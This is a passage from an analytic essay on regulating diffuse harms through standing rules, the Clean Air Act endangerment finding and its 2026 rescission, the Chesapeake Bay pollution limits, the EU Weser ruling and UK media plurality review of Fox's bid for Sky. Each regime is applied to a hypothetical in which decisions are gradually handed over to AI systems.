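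Requiring proof of individual injury keeps some unlawful conduct from ever reaching a judge because its effects are hidden or widely shared. The requirement also favors regulated companies, which can nearly always challenge an agency's order because complying costs money, while the people the agency meant to protect often cannot challenge its failure to act.

### Murthy v. Missouri

Tracing an injury is harder when the defendant influences someone else, who then causes the harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, White House officials repeatedly pressed Facebook to do more about false vaccine claims. They accused it of hiding information and sometimes paired public criticism with talk of tougher competition law. Two states and five social media users sued dozens of officials and agencies, claiming the government had pushed platforms into censoring them. The lower courts largely agreed and ordered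 officials to stop.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that order by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had shown standing. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the right to free speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the lower courts had wrongly treated the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs each as a single group. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic, and that the platform had then restricted that plaintiff's posts on the same topic. The platforms had already been removing similar posts before the pressure began, and they sometimes refused the officials' requests.

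Jill Hines, an activist in Louisiana who opposed mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to showing that government pressure led a platform to restrict her. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official had suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But the suggestion did not concern deleting groups, and Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups. Facebook had also begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacts started.

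Even conclusive proof that the officials had caused Facebook's past restrictions on Hines would not have been enough, because she wanted an order covering future conduct. By the time she joined the case in August 2022, the officials were sending few messages about the pandemic. Facebook might still have been applying rules it had adopted under pressure, but it was not a defendant, and an order against the officials would have left it free to keep those rules.

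The plaintiffs also argued that they had a right to hear what others would have said. Barrett rejected this as "startlingly broad", since it would allow every social media user to sue over the censorship of anyone whose views interested them. All citizens share an interest in open debate, and damage to it is close to what Smuha calls societal harm. The Court treated the number of people who shared this interest as a reason not to hear the claim.

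Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had demanded too much. In a 2019 case, the Court had let New York challenge a census question about citizenship because some non-citizens would predictably not answer, though the state could not say which ones. Alito thought it just as predictable that Facebook would give way to the White House and that users such as Hines would suffer. Facebook had tightened its rules several times after officials complained. Barrett answered that the census evidence had been clear and that Hines had not drawn most of the connections Alito drew for her. Alito also cited the climate case *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but Barrett replied that its more generous treatment of states did not help an individual.

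Barrett reads the record carefully, and a court would have been wrong to blame the government for every deleted post. But Alito identified a real danger when he warned officials would learn that "If a coercive campaign is carried out with enough sophistication, it may get by." Pressure that many officials apply to several companies over two years is harder to trace than one explicit threat, and it may influence public debate more.

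The plaintiffs eventually got some of what they wanted through a change of government. President Trump, who took office in January 2025, agreed with their account of events, and two of the original plaintiffs took posts in the federal health department. In March 2026 the parties signed the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, which bars three federal health and security offices from threatening social media companies in order to suppress lawful speech. The decree names five platforms and lasts ten years from the court's approval. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, not those of other users who faced the same restrictions.

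### The delegation example

Suppose a baker in the poor region sues after ten years of delegation. If her bank's AI system has refused her a loan, she has a concrete injury and knows who caused it. But a court could at most correct that refusal, and the bank's criteria may have been lawful. She has also lost, along with everyone else, the ability to change such outcomes by voting. A federal court would probably call that a complaint she shares with the whole country. She could not trace that loss to one defendant among 50,400 bodies and firms, each with its own reasons for using AI, and an order against one would not bind the rest.

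The FTC would not need a plaintiff, but it would need injured consumers, and consumers in this country have mostly gained, through cheaper loans and safer boilers. The FTC might still act against a company that lied about what its system could do. To act against the hand-overs as a whole, it would have to weigh a loss of political influence, which section 5(n) does not clearly cover, against benefits that the section does cover. Its power to ask questions would be more useful, because it could order the five AI suppliers to report each year how many decisions their models handle and, if they know, how often customers overrule them. From the first year, these reports would provide some of the exposure data that the benzene test requires, though the FTC could not put the same questions to the 400 public bodies.

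## Greenhouse gases under the US Clean Air Act, 1999 to 2026

The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a source of pollution without naming anyone the source has injured or showing that the source alone would do harm. EPA used this power in 2009 to start regulating greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. In February 2026, it decided that it had never had the power to do so and repealed all of those limits.

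### The wording of section 202(a)

Section 202(a)(1) requires EPA to set standards for air pollutants from "any class or classes of new motor vehicles" if its administrator judges that those vehicles cause or "contribute to" air pollution, and that this pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people's health or welfare.

The endangerment wording lets EPA act on a reasonable prediction of harm, before any harmful event has occurred. Until 1977 the section covered only pollution "which endangers" health or welfare. Congress then extended it to pollution reasonably anticipated to endanger them. The law also reaches well beyond illness, because another section of the act defines effects on welfare to include damage to crops and property, loss of personal comfort, and effects on weather and climate.

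The phrase "contribute to" requires EPA to show only that a source adds to the harm. If EPA had to show that the harm would disappear without that source, carmakers could correctly argue that power stations would still cause it, and power companies could make the same argument about cars.

The act still requires a responsible party, but that party is chosen for convenience and need not have done anything wrong. Drivers burn the fuel, but there are far too many of them to regulate one by one. Section 202 therefore puts the duty on the companies that make new vehicles, because they can change the engine.

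EPA must therefore first determine whether the pollution endangers people and whether the vehicles contribute to it. The Congressional Research Service's report for Congress, *Clean Air Act* (2026), explains that EPA must regulate once it has found both.

### From the 1999 petition to the 2009 finding

In October 1999, 19 organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. They cited a 1998 memorandum in which EPA's general counsel had written that the agency had authority over carbon dioxide. EPA refused in August 2003, after a new general counsel had concluded the opposite. It reasoned that climate change was not "air pollution" under the act, and that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had meant to give the agency authority over so large a question. EPA added that it would not regulate even if it had the authority, because the science was still developing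 and it preferred other ways of cutting emissions.

Massachusetts, 11 other states and several of the petitioners sued, and in 2007 they won *Massachusetts v. EPA* by five votes to four. The Supreme Court first had to decide whether the states had standing. EPA argued that a court could not remedy their injury, since limits on American cars would not stop climate change. The majority held that a partial remedy was enough, because agencies "do not generally resolve massive problems in one fell regulatory swoop" but "whittle away at them over time". It also wrote that, by any standard, US vehicles made "a meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the link between new American cars and the loss of land on the Massachusetts coast was far too speculative.

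The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and James Salzman took up the majority's phrase in a 2010 article, *Climate Change, Dead Zones, and Massive Problems in the Administrative State*. They asked how agencies can whittle effectively at problems too large for any single agency to manage.

The majority then reviewed the refusal itself and found the act's definition of "air pollutant" broad enough to cover greenhouse gases. The members of Congress who wrote section 202 might not have foreseen global warming, but they had chosen broad language so that new science would not make the act obsolete. EPA could not refuse to act because it preferred other policies. It could decline only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do. The Court did not order EPA to find that the gases were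 dangerous.

EPA made its endangerment finding in December 2009, in two steps. In the first, it considered six greenhouse gases from every source in the world and concluded that their build-up endangered current and future generations. It relied mainly on three sets of scientific assessments, which predicted more deaths from heat, more smog, rising seas and, in the long run, damage to farming. It accepted that none of the health effects came from direct exposure to the gases.

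In the second step, EPA asked whether US vehicles contributed to the build-up. In 2005 they produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of America's. The Congressional Research Service notes that this was more than the total emissions of any country except China, the United States, Russia and India. EPA acknowledged that it would usually expect a larger share from a source of local pollution. But climate change has so many sources that each can wait for the others to act first, so EPA reasoned that all contributors "must do their part", even those with small shares. It issued its first standards for cars in 2010 and for heavier trucks in 2011.

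Assessing danger and contribution separately made the finding much easier for EPA to reach. EPA assessed danger based on global emissions and contribution based on the vehicles' emissions, so it never had to determine how much of the danger came from the vehicles.

### The 2026 rescission

In its proposed rule, EPA challenged the climate science as well as the law, drawing on a draft report by outside scientists convened by the Department of Energy. A federal court later ruled that the group had broken rules on open meetings and records. In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding and Motor Vehicle Greenhouse Gas* (2026), EPA dropped the scientific challenge and argued that Congress never gave it the power to regulate greenhouse gases from motor vehicles.

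EPA now reads "air pollution" in section 202 to mean pollution that does harm through "local or regional exposure". The pollutants that Congress named in the section, such as carbon monoxide, hurt people who breathe them or form smog and acid rain nearby. Greenhouse gases harm people indirectly, by warming the planet and changing the weather. EPA also argues that Congress knew how to address a global problem when it wanted to, because it passed separate provisions in 1990 to protect the ozone layer. EPA cites a 1970 dictionary to argue that "climate" in the definition of welfare meant the usual weather of a particular region.

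Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, three lawyers at Harvard, reply in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) that section 202 does not mention local or regional exposure, and that the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in 2007. EPA answers that the Court decided only what counts as an "air pollutant" across the whole act, and left open whether greenhouse gases meet the test in section 202. EPA is right that the Court did not decide whether the gases were dangerous. But the Court also wrote that EPA had authority to regulate their emission from new motor vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with a rule under which concern about the climate could never justify such regulation.

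In its second argument, about causation, EPA now says that it must trace a "single causal chain" from the vehicles' emissions to the danger, and that those emissions must contribute to the danger "to a sufficient extent". It reads "may reasonably be anticipated" to mean "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase courts use to decide when a harm is too remote from an act to blame on it. On this reading, the words that Congress added in 1977 still allow EPA to act before harm is certain, but they also limit how long the causal chain may be.

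Some of EPA's criticisms of the 2009 finding are fair. The finding compared one year's emissions with gases that had accumulated over a very long time, and it counted every vehicle on the road although section 202 covers only new ones. EPA could correct both problems by projecting what new vehicles will emit over their lifetimes, and it would not need to judge those vehicles as though no other source existed. Under the act, a category of factories or power stations must "significantly" contribute to dangerous pollution before EPA regulates it, whereas vehicles need only contribute. EPA cites this difference to show that each kind of source needs its own finding, but the difference also suggests that the bar for vehicles is lower.

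The third argument is that regulation would be futile. EPA estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from every US vehicle, old and new, would make the world 0.013°C cooler in 2050 and 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be. Seas would be 0.09 cm lower in 2050 and 1.4 cm lower in 2100. For comparison, EPA notes that measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. EPA then halves the estimated effects because its standards would not end all emissions, which reduces the temperature difference in 2100 to 0.019°C. The halved figures are 1% or less of the projected change, which EPA considers too small to matter legally.

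The comparison with natural year-to-year variation is weak, because a lasting increase of 0.037°C would make both warm and cool years warmer. Kranz and colleagues also observe that calling emissions too small to matter is a scientific conclusion, although EPA says it decided the matter on the law alone.

EPA has a stronger argument when it asks whether a small benefit justifies the cost, which it puts at trillions of dollars. But its estimates conflict. In 2024 it estimated that its latest standards would produce net benefits, and in 2026 it estimated that repealing them would produce net benefits in three of four scenarios. The 2026 calculation left out the health effects of other pollutants from the same vehicles.

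### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

Recent Supreme Court rulings have made EPA's case stronger than it was in 2003. For 40 years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now look for the statute's single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. In 2009 EPA relied on gaps in the act. For example, Section 202 did not say whether EPA had to issue the finding and the standards together, so EPA assumed it could choose. EPA now argues that it has no such discretion where the act is silent.

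*Loper Bright* does less to weaken *Massachusetts v. EPA* itself, because the 2007 ruling did not depend on *Chevron*. The majority found the definition of "air pollutant" unambiguous and refused to defer to EPA's narrower reading.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan for moving electricity generation away from fossil fuels. EPA argues that rules pushing drivers toward electric cars are just as far-reaching. The majority in 2007 had dismissed an early version of this argument. It reasoned that EPA would have to consider cost and technology when it wrote the standards, so the power to regulate would not by itself lead to extreme measures.

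The doctrine makes diffuse harms especially awkward to regulate. A harm with sources throughout the economy needs broad rules, and the broader the rules, the more explicitly Congress must have authorized them, perhaps decades before anyone understood the harm.

### How division makes a source look negligible

Whether US vehicles contribute enough to matter depends on how the regulator divides them up and what it compares them with. The table uses EPA's 2009 figures, including its more exact global share of 4.3%, and a cut-off of 1%. The simplifying assumptions are five equal classes of vehicle, 20 equal carmakers and a fleet in which one vehicle in 15 is new each year.

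| Source | Compared with | Share | Above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles | US emissions | 23% | Yes |
| All US vehicles | World emissions | 4.3% | Yes |
| One class of vehicle | World emissions | 0.86% | No |
| One year's new vehicles in that class | World emissions | 0.06% | No |
| One carmaker's share of those new vehicles | World emissions | 0.003% | No |

The exhaust is the same in all five rows, but EPA could regulate the vehicles only in the first two.

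Any fixed cut-off has this weakness. With a 1% cut-off, an agency could not regulate any of 101 equal sources, because each contributes less than 1% of the total. The comparison with natural variation fails in the same way. If 50 equal sources together would warm the world by 2°C, each adds 0.04°C, well below the 0.14°C by which temperatures recently varied. An agency that tested the sources one at a time would exempt all 50.

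Judging a standard by its effect in a single year is just as misleading. A standard for new vehicles affects only a small part of the fleet in its first year, but after 15 or 20 years most vehicles on the road will have been built to meet it. EPA writes that only strict limits under all of its powers, covering power stations and aircraft as well as cars, might have had a material effect. If each power must pass the test by itself, EPA may not be able to use any of them.

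The argument for a cut-off is that without one, EPA could regulate anything. EPA's example is water vapour, a greenhouse gas that also comes out of exhaust pipes. Rain causes floods, drownings and slippery pavements, so EPA argues that the reasoning of its 2009 finding might require it to limit steam from cars. A power with no limit would also raise the nondelegation problem that worried Rehnquist in the benzene case. The 2009 finding covered only gases that are long-lived and well mixed in the atmosphere, and water vapour usually rains out within days. But EPA chose those criteria itself and could have changed them.

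Agencies can also abuse grouping. If motorcycles produce 0.5% of vehicle emissions, their share of the world total is about 0.02%, yet an agency that counts them with cars can regulate them as part of a 4.3% source. Some cut-off is therefore reasonable, but it should apply to a group that one rule could sensibly cover, and the legislature should define that group before anyone measures its emissions. Section 202 only partly does this, because the phrase "class or classes" lets EPA combine vehicles when it wants to regulate them and separate them when it does not.

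### The case in the D.C. Circuit

On 18 February 2026, the day EPA published the rescission, health and environmental groups challenged it in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (case number 26-1037). Twenty-four states, joined by cities and counties, filed their own challenge in March, according to Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP).

On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. In their motion, they objected that EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had not disclosed before. Menton (2026) criticises the motion, quoting from it, in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. In mid-August the court had still not ruled on the pending motions or set a timetable for arguments on the main issues. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post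 on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation, complained about the delay.

The rescission has also complicated another case for the government. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies in state court for their part in climate change. The Supreme Court scheduled argument for 5 October 2026 on whether it may do so. The Justice Department sided with the companies, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental lawyers see a contradiction, since EPA now says the act gives it no such role for vehicles and is widely expected to say the same about power stations. The department can still argue that the Constitution reserves the subject to the federal government. If that argument failed and the rescission stood, oil companies might face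 more lawsuits like Boulder's.

### The delegation example

Under a law modelled on section 202(a), the regulator in the delegation example could split its inquiry into two questions, as EPA did in 2009. It would first ask whether the 1,012,000 hand-overs together may reasonably be anticipated to endanger people's ability to change outcomes by voting. It would then ask only whether a particular class of bodies contributes to that total. A bank could no longer defend itself by saying that the government's promise would have failed even without the bank's involvement.

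The choice of class would largely determine who is regulated. One firm accounts for 20 hand-overs, or 0.002% of the total. If the country has 500 banks, together they account for 0.99%, while the 400 public bodies account for 1.2%. A cut-off of 1% would therefore cover public bodies such as the housing inspectorate and exempt every bank. The five AI suppliers would be a better choice, for the same reason that the Clean Air Act regulates carmakers rather than drivers. If they divide the market equally, each would account for roughly 20% of the hand-overs, and a standard that applied to all five would not send customers from one to another.

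Under EPA's 2026 reasoning, the regulator would probably still lose, because no single hand-over directly hurts anyone and removing one supplier would have no effect that voters could notice. An American court might also want clear authorization from Congress before letting an agency restrict the use of AI across the whole economy.

Even a sympathetic court would need to know what the standard measured. A gram of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever car it comes from, so EPA can add up grams and set a limit per mile. In the example, choosing a newspaper's lead story and choosing which boilers to inspect each count as one decision, but they do not affect voters' influence equally. The legislature would have to decide how much each kind of decision counts before the regulator could measure anyone's contribution.

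## Water pollution from many sources: a limit on the whole, then a share for each polluter

Under section 202 of the Clean Air Act, EPA starts with a class of vehicles and asks whether it contributes to dangerous pollution. In water law, regulators can start with the river or bay instead. They decide what condition the water should be in, measure its current condition, calculate how much pollution it can absorb, and divide that amount among the polluters. An ambient standard is a legal limit on the overall condition of something, such as a river, rather than on a single act.

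### From a standard to a share

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires each state to decide what a stretch of water is for, such as fishing or swimming, and to set a quality standard to match. Factories and sewage works need permits that limit what comes out of their pipes. If those limits are not enough to meet the standard, the state must list the water as impaired and calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. EPA reviews the state's work and must replace it if it is inadequate.

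To list a bay as impaired, a state needs evidence about the water, but it does not have to identify a harmful event or say when the bay became impaired, which discharge caused it or whether anyone broke the law.

EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

The first term is the sum of the wasteload allocations, the shares given to point sources, which discharge at a definite place such as a drainpipe. The second is the sum of the load allocations, which cover natural background and diffuse or "nonpoint" sources, such as fields and roads that shed pollutants when it rains. The last term is a margin of safety, included because nobody can predict exactly how the water will respond.

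Suppose a lake can take 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year. The regulator reserves 10 as a safety margin, and natural sources supply 15, which leaves 75 for polluters. If a sewage works and the surrounding farms each release 60, they must cut 45 tonnes between them. The formula does not determine how to split the 45, so that remains a political choice. Every source counts toward the total, and a small polluter cannot escape by arguing that its share is too small to matter, which is the argument EPA now makes about cars.

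Congress expected states to include these loads in their plans by February 1973. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2015), Judge Ambro recounts that states and EPA did so little that environmental groups had to sue, and that most of the work followed court orders in the 1990s. The delay shows a weakness of ambient standards. Because a regulator can act without waiting for a harmful event, no such event forces it to start.

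### The Chesapeake Bay plan

The Chesapeake Bay is the largest estuary in North America. It receives runoff from 64,000 square miles in six states and the District of Columbia, where about 18 million people live. Nitrogen and phosphorus from farms, sewage, city streets and polluted air feed algal blooms, which use up oxygen and leave "dead zones" where fish cannot survive. Sediment smothers life on the bottom. By 2010, according to environmental groups in the *Farm Bureau* case, 62% of the Bay had too little oxygen to support aquatic life.

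Governments in the Chesapeake Bay region had been signing voluntary clean-up agreements since 1983. In December 2010 EPA added a TMDL, the largest it had ever written. According to EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Executive Summary* (2010), the TMDL limits nitrogen from the surrounding land to 185.9 million pounds a year, 25% less than in 2009. It also limits phosphorus to 12.5 million pounds, a 24% cut, and sediment to 6.45 billion pounds, a 20% cut.

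The nitrogen limit is 201.63 million pounds. Point and diffuse sources on land together get 185.93 million pounds, and the remaining 15.7 million covers nitrogen that falls from the air directly onto tidal water. EPA itself took responsibility for the airborne part, through federal air pollution rules. The margin of safety adds nothing to the total because EPA left it implicit for nitrogen and phosphorus, and stated a separate margin only for sediment.

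EPA then divided the land-based limit by state and river basin. Pennsylvania received 73.93 million pounds of nitrogen, about 40% of the total, although it has no shoreline on the Bay. Virginia received 53.42 million, Maryland 39.09 million, and the other four jurisdictions a combined 19.49 million. EPA required the greatest cleanup effort from the basins whose pollution does the most damage per pound. The states proposed how to divide their shares among individual point sources and whole sectors such as agriculture. The plan consists of 276 TMDLs, one for each of three pollutants in each of 92 parts of the Bay.

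EPA also wanted "reasonable assurance" that the cuts would happen, and none of the seven draft plans from the states and the District provided enough. EPA accepted most of the proposals in the revised plans. It expected 60% of the measures to be in place by 2017 and the rest by 2025.

### The farmers' lawsuit

In January 2011 the American Farm Bureau Federation and other farming and building groups sued EPA. They accepted that the agency could set a total, but argued that a total is just a number and that EPA had no power to divide it among kinds of polluter, set target dates or ask states for assurances. They also objected that the plan intruded on land use, which states traditionally control.

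The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for EPA. Ambro reasoned that a "total" can also mean a sum of parts. His stronger argument was from the structure of the act. A state needs a TMDL only where limits on point sources are not enough, so whoever writes one has to consider diffuse sources too. EPA also won partly because its plan compelled so little. The plan imposed no land-use requirements on any farmer and had no legal force until states built it into their own programmes, and EPA had conceded that it would not bring enforcement actions under the plan itself.

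The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in February 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. But the Third Circuit relied on *Chevron* deference, which *Loper Bright* has since ended. The structural argument would still help EPA defend a new plan of this kind, but the outcome would be less certain.

### Why farms have a share but usually no permit

The Clean Water Act's federal caps on discharges apply only to point sources. A sewage works has a pipe, so a regulator can write the plant's share into its permit and punish the operator for exceeding it. Rain carries fertiliser and manure off a field in many places at once, in amounts that depend on the weather. Federal law leaves most of this runoff to the states, which can regulate it but often rely on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Large animal feeding operations are the main exception, because they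 count as point sources.

The Bay plan therefore gives a share to "agriculture" in each part of the Bay rather than to individual farms. Under EPA's regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Definitions*, such shares are best estimates and may be only "gross allotments".

A regulator can set an ambient standard without identifying who is responsible for the pollution, but it has to identify someone when pollution must be cut. If farms fall behind, EPA can withhold grants from the state or tighten the permits of sewage works and city drains. In 2010 it warned that if West Virginia missed its farm targets, the state's point sources would have to make deeper cuts. This puts pressure on the state, but it makes one polluter compensate for another, and a sewage works cannot remove more nitrogen than it receives. EPA could also require permits for some sources that do not yet need them, which would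 address the problem more directly.

### Results against the 2025 deadline

The final estimates appear in *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*, from the Chesapeake Bay Program, the partnership of federal and state governments that runs the clean-up.

| Pollutant | Cut required by the 2010 plan | Estimated cut, 2009 to 2025 | Share of current goal met |
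|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 25% | 15% | 57% |
| Phosphorus | 24% | 21.4% | 90% |
| Sediment | 20% | 6.8% | 100% |

The last column uses newer goals from a newer computer model, so it does not measure success against the 2010 limits. The difference matters most for sediment, because the current goal is only about 1% below the 2009 load and a 6.8% cut therefore counts as complete. Nitrogen was the clearest failure. Its load rose slightly in the final year, from 251.6 million pounds in 2024 (WYDaily, 2025) to 252.7 million.

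Sewage works, which have permits and public funding, made 64% of the nitrogen cuts after 2009. The Chesapeake Bay Program's draft *Management Strategies for Goal 2* (2026) credits them with 150% of the net nitrogen reduction between 2009 and 2017, when other sources added one pound for every three the sewage works removed. The sewage works have now met nearly all their commitments, and the programme expects most of the remaining nitrogen cuts to come from agriculture.

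Voluntary measures have reduced some pollution. Half of the nitrogen reduction between 2017 and 2025 came from diffuse sources, after states put more money and technical help into farming. Maryland reports that it has made 99% of its required nitrogen cuts, and West Virginia says it has met all its goals. But in several jurisdictions, growth in population, building and farm production cancelled out the gains.

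The water itself has barely improved. The Bay met 29.4% of its quality standards in 2021–23, slightly less than the 29.8% in the previous assessment, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Chesapeake Bay Sees Nutrient Drop, Water Quality Steady* (2025). Pollution estimates depend heavily on what states report about new equipment and farming practices, and measurements suggest slower progress than the estimates do, especially for phosphorus. Some measures take years to affect the water, and others may work less well in practice than in the model. A regulator that checked only whether polluters had adopted the agreed measures would miss these problems, so testing the water directly is one of the best features of an ambient standard.

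On 2 December 2025 the governments approved a revised agreement, which is voluntary like its predecessors. Under the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay Watershed Agreement* (2025), they will keep working toward the current targets until 2030, set new ones by the end of that year and aim to meet those by 2040. The BayNet's *Chesapeake Bay leaders approve cleanup plan they call achievable* points out that 2040 is 57 years after the first agreement, and that the versions of 1987, 2000 and 2014 also fell short.

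### The Weser ruling

The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 also sets ambient standards. It required member states to bring their surface waters to "good status" by 2015, subject to exemptions, and to prevent any body of water from deteriorating. Governments could argue that these were planning goals and did not bind decisions on individual projects.

Germany wanted to deepen parts of the river Weser so that larger container ships could reach Bremerhaven, Brake and Bremen. An environmental group, Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland, challenged the project, and a German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In its *Judgment in Case C-461/13* (2015), the Court ruled that authorities must refuse permission for an individual project that may cause a body of water to deteriorate, unless one of the directive's exemptions applies.

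The court also set a low bar for deterioration. According to Riverwatch's *Important ECJ decision for rivers*, a project meets it by worsening one element of water quality, even if the river's overall condition hardly changes. The directive sorts each element, such as fish or plant life, into classes. A fall of one class counts as deterioration, as does any worsening of an element already in the lowest class.

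This solves part of the Chesapeake problem, because a developer who needs permission is easy to identify and can be stopped before the damage occurs. The authority does not have to divide a total among thousands of polluters first. But the test does not reach people who never have to ask for permission, such as a farmer who spreads a little more fertiliser every year. It can also miss a series of small projects if none of them lowers an element by a whole class. Enforcement varies as well. The ban on deterioration became an important permit requirement in the German state of Lower Saxony, while the Netherlands has treated it mainly as a duty for planners.

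### The delegation example

The legislature would first have to choose a condition to protect, as a state does when it decides whether a river is for fishing or swimming. Using the same measure as in the benzene example, it could require at least half of all laws on jobs, credit and housing to have their intended effect within two years. An independent statistics office would have to measure the results and compare them with those from before the hand-overs, because laws also fail when they are badly written. The regulator would only need to show that the country had fallen below the standard, not when or why.

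The regulator would then set the limit. Suppose it estimates, using a model much cruder than a model of the Bay, that the country can meet the standard with 600,000 hand-overs. It reserves 60,000 as a margin of safety, leaving 540,000 to divide. By year ten there are 1,012,000 hand-overs, so 472,000 would have to be eliminated.

Deciding who gets a share would be harder. If the law required permits only from the 400 public bodies and the 1,000 largest firms, it would cover 32,000 hand-overs. Reversing all of them would still leave 980,000, and the other 49,000 firms would be in the same position as the Bay's farms. The regulator could instead give each of the five AI suppliers a share of 108,000 and write it into a licence, since most hand-overs depend on one of them. But each supplier would then decide which customers to cut off, giving these companies even more influence over the country.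 Recovery would also be slow, because the officials who knew how to make these decisions have retired.

Under a rule like the one in the *Weser* case, the regulator could rate public control over housing, credit and news separately, and refuse any new hand-over of decisions that might lower a rating by one class. It would not have to divide a limit into shares. The rule could stop an agency from automating all its housing inspections at once, but it would probably not stop 400 bodies from each handing over three decisions a year, at least until a rating had reached the lowest class, where any further loss would count.

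## Media plurality rules: limiting control of news without proof of wrongdoing

Media plurality means that control of the news is spread among enough different owners. A plurality rule protects the overall condition of a country's news supply, as a water quality standard does for a body of water. It is also related to gradual disempowerment, because it limits how much influence over public opinion one person can hold.

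### Why concentration counts as a danger in itself

When the UK Parliament debated its media merger rules in 2003, the minister Lord McIntosh called it dangerous for one owner to have too much control over the media, since such an owner could influence opinions and set the political agenda. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, repeats his statement in its *Public interest test for the proposed acquisition of Sky plc* (2017). On this reasoning, nobody has to prove that an owner published a false story, injured a reader or had a bad motive.

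A rule that required proof of wrongdoing would work badly for media ownership. An owner who keeps a story out of the news leaves little evidence, and readers cannot complain about an article they never saw. By the time the abuse is obvious, the owner may be powerful enough to frighten the politicians who would have to act.

The Enterprise Act 2002 lets a minister intervene in a media merger to protect "a sufficient plurality of persons with control of the media enterprises" serving each audience. The minister asks Ofcom for advice and may then refer the merger to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for a full investigation.

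### Fox's bid for Sky

In December 2016, 21st Century Fox offered to buy the 61% of the broadcaster Sky that it did not already own. Sky runs Sky News, a 24-hour channel. The Murdoch Family Trust held about 39% of the votes in Fox and a similar share in News Corp, which publishes *The Sun* and *The Times*. The European Commission found no competition problem, but the culture secretary issued an intervention notice on 16 March 2017 over media plurality and, separately, Fox's commitment to broadcasting standards.

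Ofcom had to decide only whether the deal might harm the public interest, which is a low threshold. It measures plurality by how many news sources are available, how much people use them, and how much impact they have. Impact is the hardest to measure, so Ofcom relies on proxies such as whether audiences trust a source. It also considers evidence that can't be quantified, including an owner's access to politicians.

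Ofcom compares television, radio, print and online news using a measure called share of reference. It asks people which news sources they use and how often, gives more weight to frequent use, and calculates each provider's share of the total. Suppose one person watches the BBC seven days a week and reads *The Sun* on three, while another watches the BBC on five days and Sky News on five. If each day's use of a source counts as one reference, there are 20 references. The BBC has 12 of them, or 60%, although it reaches both people. Sky News has 25% and *The Sun* 15%, so someone who controlled both would have 40%.

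Ofcom's real figures came from its 2016 survey:

| News provider | Adults reached | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 77% | 42% |
| ITN, which supplies ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 | 39% | 11% |
| Sky News and News Corp combined | 31% | 10% |
| Daily Mail and General Trust | 17% | 4% |

Ofcom advised in June 2017 that the deal raised plurality concerns, and the culture secretary referred it to the CMA in September. The CMA had to apply a stricter standard and decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the deal could be expected to harm the public interest.

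Fox argued that a 10% share was too small to matter. In *21st Century Fox, Inc and Sky Plc* (2018), the CMA replied that nearly all other providers were much smaller and that no new one had exceeded 1%. Sky News alone reached 21% of adults and News Corp 14%. Their combined reach was 31%, so only about 4% can have used both, and the deal would have joined two mostly separate audiences. The Murdoch trust would also have been the only owner with significant control of news on television, in print, online and on radio. A story from *The Sun* would carry more weight if Sky News repeated it.

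The CMA thought the two newsrooms might gradually start to promote or play down the same stories, in ways too subtle for impartiality rules to catch. It did not claim that the family would dictate Sky's coverage. It considered what the family would be able to do after the deal and gave little weight to the family's stated intentions, because nobody could review the matter again without another merger.

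Fox passed the other test, which concerned its conduct. The CMA examined phone hacking at the family's British newspapers and sexual harassment at Fox News in the United States, and still found Fox genuinely committed to broadcasting standards. It advised against the deal because of the control the deal would create.

The audience figures are reasonably solid, but the conclusion that the family would have "too much" influence is a judgement, and another panel could have read the same evidence differently. The act does not define "sufficient" plurality, and the CMA did not think it could be defined by any set of figures. The CMA's evidence of political influence included the fact that the Murdochs and News Corp's representatives met ministers far more often than other newspaper owners did, though Ofcom had called such meetings only a proxy for influence.

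Fox offered to give Sky News an independent editorial board. Ofcom had thought an early version of the offer would ease its concerns, but the CMA rejected the offer, along with a plan to make Sky News a separate company owned by Fox. Sky News would still have depended on Fox for money, and outsiders would have struggled to detect pressure on its editors. The CMA recommended selling Sky News to Disney or another suitable buyer, and blocking Fox's takeover of Sky if no sale was possible.

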